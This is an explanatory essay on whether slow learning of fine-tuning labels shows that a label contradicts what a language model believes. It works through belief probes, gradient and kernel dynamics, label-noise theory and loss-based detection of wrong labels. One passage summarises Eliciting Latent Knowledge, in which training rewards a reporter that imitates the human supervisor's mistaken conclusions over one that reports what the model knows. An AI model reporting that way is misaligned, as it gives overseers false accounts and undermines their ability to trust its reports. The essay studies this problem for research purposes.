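# Learning speed as evidence that training labels conflict with what a model believes

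## What learning speed could reveal about a training label

A neural network learning from labelled examples fits some labels within a few passes over the data and others only after many. Wrong labels are often among the slow ones. Learning speed might therefore show where a label contradicts something the network already represents as true, even when the supervisor (the person, weaker model or automatic grader that supplies the labels) is mistaken or lying.

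Suppose a language model can name the capital of any country, state or province, and a developer trains it further on 1,001 questions about capitals, each paired with an answer. A thousand of these answers match the ones the model would have given anyway. The other gives Australia's capital as Sydney, but the model would have answered Canberra before this training.

The model's knowledge of capitals comes from pretraining. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe it in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, developers feed the model the opening of a passage, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next word. The developers then slightly adjust its parameters to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and usually uses far less data. The form used here is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies the answer and training raises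 its probability.

The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For a question x with given label y it is ordinarily

loss = −ln p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that label. Suppose the model puts 98% on Canberra and 1% on Sydney. The label "Canberra" would start with a loss of 0.02, and the label "Sydney" starts at 4.6. Each gradient step takes a small batch of examples, computes which way every parameter would have to move to lower the batch's average loss, and moves them all slightly in that direction. One pass through all 1,001 questions is an epoch. The losses on the Sydney label, epoch by epoch, form its loss trajectory, and its learning speed is how quickly that trajectory falls. A crude but serviceable measure is the number of epochs before "Sydney" reaches a probability of one half, where the loss drops to 0.69.

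The thousand labels the model agrees with are past that mark before training starts, while the probability of Sydney has to rise from 1%. But a large loss also produces a large gradient, so the rise may not be slow.

### Three measures of what a model believes

"Belief" is shorthand here for what a model represents as true, and researchers measure it in three ways.

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it before training. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural standard from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently gives that claim, or an equivalent one, when asked directly. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to test for conflict. They give the untuned model each training question as multiple choice and flag the question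 if the model assigns a high probability to an answer other than the label.

A second way is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activations. Its only input is the numbers the model computes while processing the question. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether somebody believes a claim.

The third is to check whether the model uses the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the models for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that believes the false temperature should use it in both.

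These measures can disagree for mundane reasons. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and half contained one edit that broke the inference. The model answered YES every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid cases with an AUC of 0.96 (the chance that a random valid case scores above a random invalid one). Most of this information was also present in the model's output probabilities, which ranked the cases with an AUC of 0.89. The model always answered YES because the probabilities for all the cases fell on the YES side of the decision threshold. Correcting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

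A shifted threshold does not fully explain why probes find more knowledge than a model's output probabilities do. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scored models on how often they rank a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question, which a uniform shift leaves unchanged. Probes still found more knowledge, by a relative margin that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% to 57% across models. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. How much of this kind of gap is real remains in dispute. Villuri and colleagues found that when models generate free answers, ten features of the visible answer text could match or beat a probe.

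A model can also use a claim in one task and reject it in another. One model that Slocum and colleagues trained applied a false inverse-cube law of gravity when solving physics problems, but identified the law as false when they asked it to critique a text asserting it. It is hard to say which behavior reflects the model's belief. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Filan asked Hase, an interpretability researcher, whether a belief is whatever controls the model's answers or something underneath that the answers may not reveal. Hase called the problem really tricky. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) adds that a belief is judged correct or incorrect by whether it is true, so carrying information is not enough. For example, tracks in snow carry information about a wolf, but the snow has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein treat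 belief as a matter of degree, judged by accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

The choice of how to measure belief matters for learning speed because the loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. Suppose a developer fine-tuned the YES-saying model on an invalid conclusion labeled YES. The label would contradict what the probe detects, but the model already answers YES, so the loss would start low and there would be little slowness to observe. This follows from the definition of the loss, without any experiment, and suggests that learning speed tracks the beliefs a model expresses better than the ones it conceals.

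### Label against belief, belief against world

A training label may be true or false, and the model may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about what the label states.

| | Given label is true | Given label is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief is true** | Agreement, fast learning expected (label Canberra, belief Canberra) | Conflict, slow learning expected (label Sydney, belief Canberra) |
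| **Belief is false** | Conflict, slow learning expected (label Canberra, belief Sydney) | Agreement if both contain the same error, fast learning expected (label Sydney, belief Sydney) |
| **No belief** | Nothing to contradict, often slow anyway | Nothing to contradict, often slow anyway |

If a question has more than two possible answers, the label and the belief can also conflict when both are false, as when the label for Australia's capital is Melbourne and the model's belief is Sydney.

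Learning speed can be evidence of whether a training label agrees with the model's belief. Inferring from this whether the label is true requires a further premise about whether the label or the belief is more reliable. The loss depends only on the label and the model's probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish a false label that contradicts a true belief from a true label that contradicts a false one.

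That premise does a lot of work. Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose that a fraction e of labels is false, a fraction m of beliefs is false, and the errors fall independently. Given a conflict, the chance that the label is the false one is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)].

If 5% of the labels and 1% of the model's beliefs are false, 84% of the flagged labels are false. If 20% of the beliefs are false, that share drops to 17%, and most of the flagged labels are true ones that correct the model's mistakes. Even a perfect detector of conflict would miss every false label that matches a false belief, which is a fraction m of the false labels. These figures assume that errors in the labels and beliefs are independent. That is optimistic, because people wrote the text the model learned from, so a popular misconception is likely to appear in both.

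Researchers who clean up datasets tend to treat a label that a model learns slowly as a bad label. Xue and colleagues instead take the slowly learned label as ground truth, describe the model's contrary answer as an incorrect belief, and try to correct the model with further pretraining on authoritative sources. Both interpretations may be right for the data in question, but neither can be inferred from the loss curve.

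The bottom row of the table shows another problem, which is that a label can start with a high loss because the model doesn't know the answer. If the model has read very little about a district, it may spread its probability for the capital evenly over fifty towns. Any of those towns, whether or not it is the true capital, then starts at a loss of ln 50, or about 3.9, which is not far below the 4.6 of the contradicted label. Language models are also slow to learn unfamiliar facts, so slow learning alone cannot distinguish a contradiction from a gap in knowledge. The model's probabilities before training can help, because they concentrate on a rival answer when the model has a contrary belief and are spread over many answers when it has none.

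### How labels come to be wrong

An annotator who knows that the answer is Canberra may click on the wrong row and enter Lima. Such a slip is the clearest case of random error, because nothing about the question predicts it.

Labeling errors that come from ignorance are harder to interpret. An annotator who doesn't know the capital of Australia guesses among Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Annotators guess mostly on hard questions, and their wrong guesses are plausible, so the errors are partly predictable from the input. The model is also most likely to be unsure on those questions.

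An annotator who thinks a capital is always the largest city might enter Sydney, Toronto, Istanbul and Auckland as the capitals of Australia, Canada, Turkey and New Zealand. Each label contradicts what the model believes, but a single rule covers them all. A model that learns the rule can fit the labels quickly, so slow learning no longer warns of the conflict. A consistent bias is enough to produce such patterned errors, even without bad faith.

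A deliberate lie differs from all of these in the supervisor's intent, but not necessarily in the data. One false capital city among a thousand true ones looks exactly like a slip, and lies that follow a rule look like bias. Unlike a careless annotator, a liar can choose which facts to falsify and what other examples to put around them. The supervisor's motives aren't part of the training data, so learning speed can't directly show whether a false label is a lie or an honest mistake.

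### Where the idea comes from

The underlying observation came from research on why neural networks generalise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomised the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary image networks fitted the random labels essentially perfectly with unchanged training settings, but their accuracy on new images was 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

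Most people took this as a lesson about capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still concludes from it that the learning algorithm generalises well without having a simple model class. For label checking the result is, if anything, discouraging, because a network can end up fitting any label. Speed was a side observation. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer overall, but the loss was slower to start falling, and convergence slowed as the share of corrupted labels rose. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that networks took longer to start learning random labels on real photographs than labels on images of random pixels. They suggested that photographs from one category resemble each other, which makes it harder to assign them arbitrary labels. This was an early hint that a wrong label is learned slowly because similar examples have different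 labels.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn regular patterns before they fit random labels. They corrupted between 20% and 80% of a training set and tracked accuracy on separate, clean images. With random labels, that accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as the network fitted the noise. They also trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different starting points. On real data, it classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. So examples with their original labels can also be slow to learn, because they are hard.

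These small networks were trained from random parameters on handwritten digits and small photographs, so they had no beliefs from pretraining. A random label could contradict only what the network had learned from other examples in the same run. The Sydney case is a different setting because the label contradicts knowledge the model acquired long before.

Interest in what a model knows and its supervisor doesn't comes from a separate source, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose footage looks good. Some plans tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not forecast the false footage. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model to report such things.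 The obvious method is to train a "reporter" on questions that people have answered, but two different reporters would fit those answers. One translates what the predictor represents, and the other works out what a human would conclude from the footage. If the people ever make a mistake, the second reporter reproduces it and gets the lower loss, so training on a wrong label rewards imitating the supervisor over answering honestly.

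In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider a case where the error rate may need to be as low as one in a billion. They suggest finding labels that are overly surprising or that influence the reporter unusually strongly, partly by using gradients of the loss, and then discarding those labels or checking them more carefully. This is close to using learning speed to flag suspect labels. They did not test the proposal experimentally, and it works best if training on clean data already favours the honest reporter. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a forum index of writing on the subject, calls it an open problem and lists posts from as late as April 2026.

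Some steps in the argument from a slowly learned label to a lying supervisor are much better supported than others. Arpit and colleagues showed in direct tests that networks fit regular labels before random ones. Several groups have directly measured beliefs in pretrained models, with the disagreements described above. The evidence that labels contradicting such beliefs are slow to learn is less direct. Xue and colleagues report that confident wrong answers resist correction and make convergence slow or unstable, but they measure the share of examples still unlearned after training has converged, about 15% on average across ten datasets, rather than learning speed.

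Inferring conflict from slow learning is weaker than predicting slow learning from conflict. Conflict with pretraining is only one of five causes that Xue and colleagues identify for those unlearned examples. The others are missing knowledge, contradictions within the training set, overwriting by later data, and too little training on rare or complex patterns. Concluding that a conflicting label is false also requires outside knowledge of whether the model or the supervisor errs more often. The experiments of Zhang and of Arpit used randomly drawn false labels, and Xue and colleagues assumed the supervisor was right, so applying these results to a dishonest supervisor is extrapolation.

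## Why a label that contradicts the model is learned slowly

The model learns the label "Sydney" slowly mostly because gradient steps on the other training examples undo much of the progress it makes on that label. On its own, the label should be one of the faster ones to learn, because its high starting loss produces a large gradient.

### How a step on one example changes the loss on another

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and ℓᵢ for the loss on example i. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ has one entry per parameter, which gives how steeply ℓᵢ rises as that parameter increases. A training step on example j with step size η moves the parameters by −η∇ℓⱼ. If the step is small, the loss on example i changes by roughly its slope times the movement, summed over all the parameters:

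change in ℓᵢ ≈ −η ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ.

The dot is an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A step on example j lowers the loss on example i when the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it when they point in opposite directions. For i = j the product is the squared length of the gradient, so a small enough step on an example always lowers its own loss. In a batch, the effects of the examples add up.

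Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use this first-order rule to trace which training examples influenced a prediction. In their test on a small network for handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step had a correlation of 0.978 for 100 random test images. The rule applies to plain gradient descent and needs adjusting for optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step.

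The next ingredient is the gradient itself. A classifier computes a score for every possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The loss −ln p(y | x), known as cross-entropy, then has a very simple slope with respect to the scores:

p − y,

the prediction minus the label. Here p lists the model's probabilities, and y has a 1 for the given label and a 0 for every other answer. Suppose the model puts 98% on Canberra, 1% on Sydney and 1% on Melbourne. The label "Sydney" gives (0.98, −0.99, 0.01), and since training moves against the gradient, the step lowers Canberra's score and raises Sydney's. The label "Canberra" gives (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), which is roughly a sixtieth as long.

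To get from scores to parameters, one multiplies p − y by the network's Jacobian J, which records how each score responds to each parameter. As Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, a wrong label affects the gradient only through p − y. Putting this into the first-order rule gives

change in ℓᵢ ≈ −η (pᵢ − yᵢ)ᵀ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) (pⱼ − yⱼ), with K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = JᵢJⱼᵀ.

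K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much changing the parameters to move the scores for one input also moves the scores for another, so it should be large for two phrasings of the same question and small for unrelated questions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a version of this formula, due to Ren and Sutherland, to the fine-tuning of language models, but only for the first token (word or word piece) of the answer, because the dynamics of a whole sequence are more complex.

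### A large gradient and a late finish

A contradicted label takes longer to learn partly because its score starts further below that of the model's preferred answer, while the push on its score is only slightly stronger. Canberra's score is ln 98, or about 4.6, above Sydney's. If the model had given Sydney one chance in a million, the gap would be about 13.8, three times as wide, but the push on Sydney's score would rise only from 0.99 to 1.

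The other reason is that training on correctly labelled examples works against learning the contradictory label. Suppose the training set contains two phrasings of the question about Australia, one labelled Canberra and the other Sydney, and, for simplicity, that any parameter change moves the scores for both equally (K is the identity matrix). At the starting probabilities, a step on the Sydney example lowers that example's loss by 1.94η, while a step on the Canberra example raises the Sydney example's loss by only 0.03η. It would take 66 correctly labelled phrasings to offset the step on the Sydney example, because the model already fits their labels and their gradients are almost zero.

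That changes as the false label becomes more probable. Once the model is at 50% Canberra, 49% Sydney and 1% Melbourne, the Sydney example lowers its own loss by 0.51η per step and the Canberra example raises that same loss by 0.50η, so a single correct phrasing cancels nearly all the progress. The examples that agree with the model's original answer counteract the false label weakly at first and more strongly as the answer shifts.

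Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, observed the same combination in a network trained on images of handwritten digits, 20,000 of which had been given random labels. Throughout training, the randomly labelled images contributed more to the average update than the correctly labelled ones, but the network took much longer to learn them. Their explanation is that the gradients of easy examples agree, so one update helps the network learn many of them at once. They also dispute the common reading of Arpit and colleagues' work, that a network learns the regular patterns before it starts to learn the noise. The network that Liu, Lin and Jaggi measured learned both from the beginning, at different speeds.

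### The kernel account

If the kernel stays fixed, the pairwise rule fully describes training. With squared loss, ½(u − y)², and a single number u as the prediction for each example, each step on the full training set multiplies the vector of errors y − u by the matrix I − ηK. Here I is the identity matrix, and K now holds the kernel value for every pair of examples.

The eigenvectors of such a matrix are patterns of error across the training set. Each step multiplies a pattern by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, without mixing it with other patterns. Patterns with large eigenvalues, which involve many examples whose gradients reinforce each other, disappear quickly. An error confined to one example, among neighbours with different labels, consists mainly of patterns with small eigenvalues, so it disappears slowly.

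Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used this to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, as Zhang and colleagues had observed. They proved that after k steps the total distance between labels and predictions is, up to a small error,

‖y − u(k)‖ ≈ √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ · y)² ),

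where vᵢ · y is the amount of the label list that lies along the i-th eigenvector. They then computed the eigenvectors for pairs of classes from two standard image collections. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. When they constructed labels that lay entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, training was slower still.

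The theorem covers a two-layer network with squared loss, small random starting weights and a fixed second layer. The network must also be very wide to keep the kernel nearly constant. The sufficient number of neurons grows with at least the seventh power of the number of examples, which for a thousand examples is 10²¹ before any other factors. A pretrained language model is far from meeting these conditions, so the kernel account is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number of steps.

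### A hundred examples, ten of them flipped

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a case small enough to solve exactly. Take 100 examples whose true label is +1 and flip ten of the labels to −1. Let the kernel be

K = 11ᵀ + 0.01·I,

where 1 is a column of a hundred ones. Every pair of different examples has a kernel value of 1, and every example has a value of 1.01 with itself. One can think of a hundred photographs of the same kind of object, each with some faint peculiarity in the background. The loss is squared and all predictions start at 0.

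This kernel has only two rates. If all predictions move together, the eigenvalue is 100.01. For any pattern of changes that adds up to zero across the examples, it is 0.01. The average label is 0.8, so each correct label is 0.8 + 0.2 and each flipped label is 0.8 − 1.8. Training fits the shared 0.8 at the fast rate and the remainder at the slow one. In continuous time the predictions are

- correct examples: 1 − 0.8e^(−100.01t) − 0.2e^(−0.01t)
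- flipped examples: −1 − 0.8e^(−100.01t) + 1.8e^(−0.01t)

With a step size of 0.005, the fast part halves at every step. After five steps all hundred predictions are near 0.78, including the ten for the flipped examples, which are labelled −1. The error on the flipped examples has grown from 1 to almost 1.8, and their loss has roughly tripled. The error starts to fall only after this, at a rate of 0.01, and the predictions for the flipped examples take about 11,800 steps to return to their starting value of zero.

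The first-order rule accounts for all of this. On the first step, a flipped example's own gradient lowers its loss by 1.01η and the nine other flipped examples lower it by another 9η, but the ninety correct examples raise it by 90η. Once all the predictions have reached 0.8, each flipped example has an error of 1.8, against 0.2 for a correct one, so its gradient is nine times as large. The ten flipped examples together now lower its loss by 32.43η per step, and the ninety correct ones raise it by 32.40η. The net decrease of 0.03η comes entirely from the 0.01 in the kernel that distinguishes each example from the others. Without that term, the model could never fit the flipped labels.

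If pretraining has already brought every prediction to 0.8 before training on the flipped labels begins, there is no shared error left to remove. The error on the flipped examples starts at 1.8 and declines at the slow rate from the first step. If pretraining had instead made the model completely certain, with every prediction at 1, training on the ten flipped labels would quickly lower all the predictions to 0.8. The error on the flipped examples would fall a little at first, while the error on the correct examples would rise.

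| All predictions start at | Error on flipped labels, before and after the fast phase | Error on correct labels, before and after the fast phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prior knowledge) | 1 → 1.8 | 1 → 0.2 |
| 0.8 (pretrained) | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| 1 (pretrained and certain) | 2 → 1.8 | 0 → 0.2 |

In all three cases, the remaining errors then shrink at a rate of 0.01. So a loss that rises before it falls is a sign that the model is learning the contrary answer during the same run. If the model already held the contrary answer before the run, its loss may simply start high and fall slowly. In the middle row, errors on correct and flipped labels shrink by the same percentage at each step, so the flipped ones reach any given threshold later only because they started further from it.

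When the model that starts at 0.8 trains on only one flipped example, the kernel has a single entry, 1.01, and the prediction falls below zero after about 116 steps instead of 11,800. The model starts with the same belief in both runs, but here no other example supports it. **A label that contradicts a belief is slow to learn mainly when the rest of the training set keeps supporting that belief.** Whether the thousand correct answers about other capitals support "Canberra" in this way depends on how much a change that helps "Sydney" also disturbs the answers about Ottawa and Ankara. That depends on how similar the gradients of these examples are, which researchers can measure.

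The predictions of real networks also change direction during training. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) tracked the predicted probabilities for individual images, including 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with flipped labels. Predictions for easy, correctly labelled images converged quickly. Those for flipped images typically zigzagged, which the paper attributes to the influence of neighbouring examples. Some images in a clean training set also had zigzag paths, possibly because they were ambiguous, so a zigzag alone does not identify a wrong label. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of step-by-step analysis to explain why a language model's confidence in a response can rise and then fall during supervised fine-tuning.

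### When early learning is provable

The kernel in the hundred-example model was chosen to illustrate this effect. Several groups have proved that something similar happens when a classifier has to learn the shared feature.

The early-learning theorem of Liu, Razavian and colleagues concerns a linear classifier. Each input is a point in p dimensions, drawn from one of two Gaussian clouds centred on v and −v, where v is a unit vector. The correct label identifies the cloud the point came from. With probability Δ, the result of a fair coin flip replaces that label, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The classifier starts from random weights and is trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

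The theorem requires the spread of the clouds to be small relative to a bound that depends on Δ. The number of dimensions must lie between (1 − Δ/2)n and n, where n is the number of examples. As n and p grow, the following then holds with probability approaching one, for some time T at least of order 1/η:

- Before T, each step moves the classifier towards the correct separation of the clouds. On the wrongly labelled examples, the share that the classifier assigns to their *true* class rises from about one half to more than 99.99%.
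- Over the same period, the coefficients p − y shrink on average for correctly labelled examples and grow for wrongly labelled ones.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every label, including all the wrong ones.

The proof follows the same logic as the example above. At the start the coefficients are all of similar size, so the gradient points towards the average of the labelled examples, which is close to the direction v because most labels are right. As the classifier improves, the gradients from the correctly labelled examples shrink towards zero and those from the wrongly labelled ones dominate. The overall gradient then points largely in directions unrelated to v, and there are enough dimensions to fit each wrong label separately.

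Each of the theorem's assumptions limits how far it applies to a mistaken supervisor. The theorem assumes that the wrong labels are random and in the minority. It also assumes that the classifier starts untrained, like the networks in the Zhang and Arpit papers, so it does not cover beliefs from pretraining.

The wrong labels don't have to be random if there are few enough of them among similar inputs. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) assumes that the inputs form tight clusters, each with one true label, and caps the fraction of wrong labels in every cluster. For labels of +1 and −1, the cap is at most a quarter. A sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer then predicts the true label for every training example after a limited number of steps. To fit the wrong labels, its weights must move much further from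 their starting values. It doesn't matter which examples in a cluster are mislabelled, so the result holds even if a supervisor picks them deliberately. But if the supervisor mislabels a whole cluster, the cap is exceeded and the result guarantees nothing about that cluster, even if the labels elsewhere are correct.

Both results rely on simple dynamics, the first because its classifier is linear and the second because its network stays near its starting weights. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang et al., 2025) extends the theory to a small convolutional network that learns its features during training. At the end of the first stage, the loss is at most ln 2 on every correctly labelled example and at least ln 2 on every flipped one. A loss of ln 2 corresponds to a probability of one half, so in this setting that threshold separates correct labels from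 flipped ones perfectly. In a simulation with 100 examples and a flip probability of 10%, accuracy on the flipped labels first dropped to zero and then climbed, as the theory predicts. An ordinary image network trained on two CIFAR-10 categories with 20% of labels flipped behaved similarly.

The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute in advance when the first stage will end on real data, and suggests watching for the peak in validation accuracy. Its analysis also covers only randomly flipped labels.

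In one recent experiment, by contrast, networks fitted wrong answers faster than right ones in the first epochs of training. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) with a share of the answers replaced at random. The effect appeared with several optimisers, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Liu and Lu trained on the full dataset at every step, and they attribute the effect to the first-order rule: the gradients of the two groups partly conflict, but both losses fall, and the fall per example is larger in the small group of wrong answers. They expect mini-batches to weaken or remove the effect.

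Modular addition is an unusual task, because networks typically memorise the training answers long before they find the rule. A plausible reading is that the correct answers gain no advantage from being in the majority until the network has a feature that they share. The paper argues that the effect is broader and also reports it for handwritten digits. With 5% of the labels corrupted, accuracy after the first epoch was 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the correct ones. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, a network that is right about 2.86% of images will match (1 − 0.0286)/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels without having learned any of them. By the second epoch, accuracy was 46% on the correct labels and 6% on the wrong ones. The modular addition result still stands, and it means that the early order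 of learning depends on the task and the training procedure.

### Learning speed as code length

How quickly a model learns a label depends on the other labels in the training set. We can use information theory to measure learning speed for the whole set at once. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and the same untrained model, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few symbols as possible. An efficient code uses −ln p nats for an outcome to which the model gives probability p, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. After each label, both parties train the model on everything sent so far and use it to predict the next one. The code length of each label is therefore the model's loss on it just before training on it, and the sum of these losses is the code length of the whole set. A model that learns the labels quickly has low losses from early on, so the code is short.

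Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, connect this sum to Bayesian statistics. By the chain rule of probability,

ln P(D) = Σᵢ ln P(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁),

where D is the dataset and P(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to all the data before seeing any. The right-hand side is the sum of next-example losses with the sign reversed. Lyle and colleagues hold the data fixed and compare models. For the question of wrong labels one can do the opposite, keeping the model and the inputs fixed and comparing two sets of labels.

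A very simple learner ignores the inputs and predicts each label from the counts so far, adding one to each count so that it starts at 50:50. If all 100 labels are +1, the code length is 4.6 nats. One flipped label raises it to 9.2 nats, and ten raise it to 35.1. The order of the labels doesn't affect these totals.

The loss on an individual label depends on the order of the labels. A single flipped label has a loss of 4.6 nats if it comes last, after 99 labels of +1, but only 0.7 if it comes first, the same as a correct label in that position. The correct labels that follow then have a higher loss, because the flipped one has made them more surprising. Averaging over random orders separates the two again (about 3.7 nats for the flipped label and 0.06 for a correct one), but every order needs its own training run. A cleaner way to test one label is to compare the total loss with the label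 as given to the total with the alternative label. This is also a comparison between two sets, and repeating it for every label would take a lot of compute for a large model.

Flipping all 100 labels returns the code length to 4.6 nats. A short code shows that the labels are consistent with each other under the model, but consistent labels can all be false. This learner starts with no preference between true and false labels, so its total code length is the same whether the supervisor is always honest or always dishonest. A pretrained model would start with a preference for the true labels and need extra nats to encode the false set, but only until it had learned to expect the reversal.

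The kernel account leads to much the same quantity. Arora and colleagues measure the complexity of a set of labels by yᵀK⁻¹y and use it to bound the error on new data. To compute it, they square the component of the labels along each eigenvector of K, divide by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and add the results. In the hundred-example model, it is 1 for the true labels, about 3,600 when ten are flipped, and 1 when all are flipped. Lyle and colleagues note that it resembles the part of the marginal likelihood that measures fit.

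Lyle and colleagues prove that gradient descent can estimate a lower bound on ln P(D) for linear models and for neural networks in the limit of infinite width, using a procedure that retrains the model to convergence each time it adds an example. For ordinary networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, they only conjecture that the sum of training losses behaves similarly. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, architectures with a lower sum tended to have a lower loss on new images.

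Ordinary training also goes through the data many times, and only the first pass resembles the code. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on the label it is predicting, so the later part of a loss trajectory measures memorisation.

Finally, a set of labels can have a short code and still take many steps to learn. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relays an objection by Lotfi and colleagues to describing the marginal likelihood as training speed. They point out that a model can need more steps to converge and still have the higher marginal likelihood, because its first predictions were better. Similarly, labels that mostly match what a pretrained model already believes can have a short code even if the last few take thousands of steps to learn.

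## Finding wrong labels from loss curves and forgetting

Twenty epochs of training on 50,000 examples produce a million loss values, one per example per epoch. To decide which labels to recheck, a developer has to reduce each example's 20 losses to one or two numbers, rank the examples by them, and look at the bottom of the ranking.

Researchers proposed most of these statistics between 2018 and 2022. They usually tested a statistic by corrupting some labels at random, training an image classifier from scratch, and counting how many of the corrupted labels it found. This shows whether the statistic can find random errors that contradict the rest of the training set. A few studies fine-tuned pretrained language models instead, which is closer to the Sydney example, but they did not compare the labels with the answers the model gave before fine-tuning.

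### Averages over the epochs

The simplest statistics come from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. Let pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) be the probability that the model gives to example i's label after epoch e, and let E be the number of epochs. Then

confidence μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

variability σᵢ = √( (1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)² ).

A third statistic, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the given label is the model's most probable answer. "Confidence" here means confidence in the given label, even when the model gives another answer a higher probability. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to Canberra therefore has almost no confidence on the example labelled Sydney.

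All three need only one probability or one yes-or-no value per example per epoch. Training already computes these values, so a developer can save them along the way, but values for different examples then come from different points in the epoch. Alternatively, the developer can run an extra pass over the data after every epoch. Wenderoth (2024), in *Diagnosing Medical Datasets with Training Dynamics*, did this for 182,822 medical exam questions, which lengthened a 16-hour run to about 18 hours.

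Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on four datasets and plotted confidence against variability. Most examples had high confidence and low variability, which they called easy to learn. A smaller group was low on both, and they suspected that many of these hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels.

To check, they used WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank to fill using one of two given names or nouns. They flipped 1% of the labels, choosing only from the easy-to-learn examples, and retrained the model. Its confidence on the flipped examples dropped to a low level. A classifier that used only confidence as input then separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly. The test was undemanding, because half of its examples had flipped labels and all of those had been easy to learn before the flip.

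The classifier did less well on errors that nobody had planted. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 original WinoGrande examples, and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 100 examples from each dataset without seeing the original labels or the classifier's verdicts. According to *Dataset Cartography*, 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples were mislabelled or ambiguous. (The sample supposedly included 50 flagged examples per dataset, which is hard to square with the 31 that the classifier found.)

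The flipped WinoGrande labels resemble the Sydney label more than those in most tests in this literature, because they contradicted answers that a pretrained model gave reliably. But the model gave those reliable answers during an earlier fine-tuning run on the same data, so we can't tell whether the flipped labels conflicted with pretraining or only with the other training examples.

Some invented trajectories show what information these averages preserve and lose. Each question has two possible answers, and each entry is the probability the model assigns to the given label after that epoch. The rare example has a correct label but resembles nothing else in the training set. Annotators disagree about the label of the disputed example.

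| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Rare | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Disputed | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
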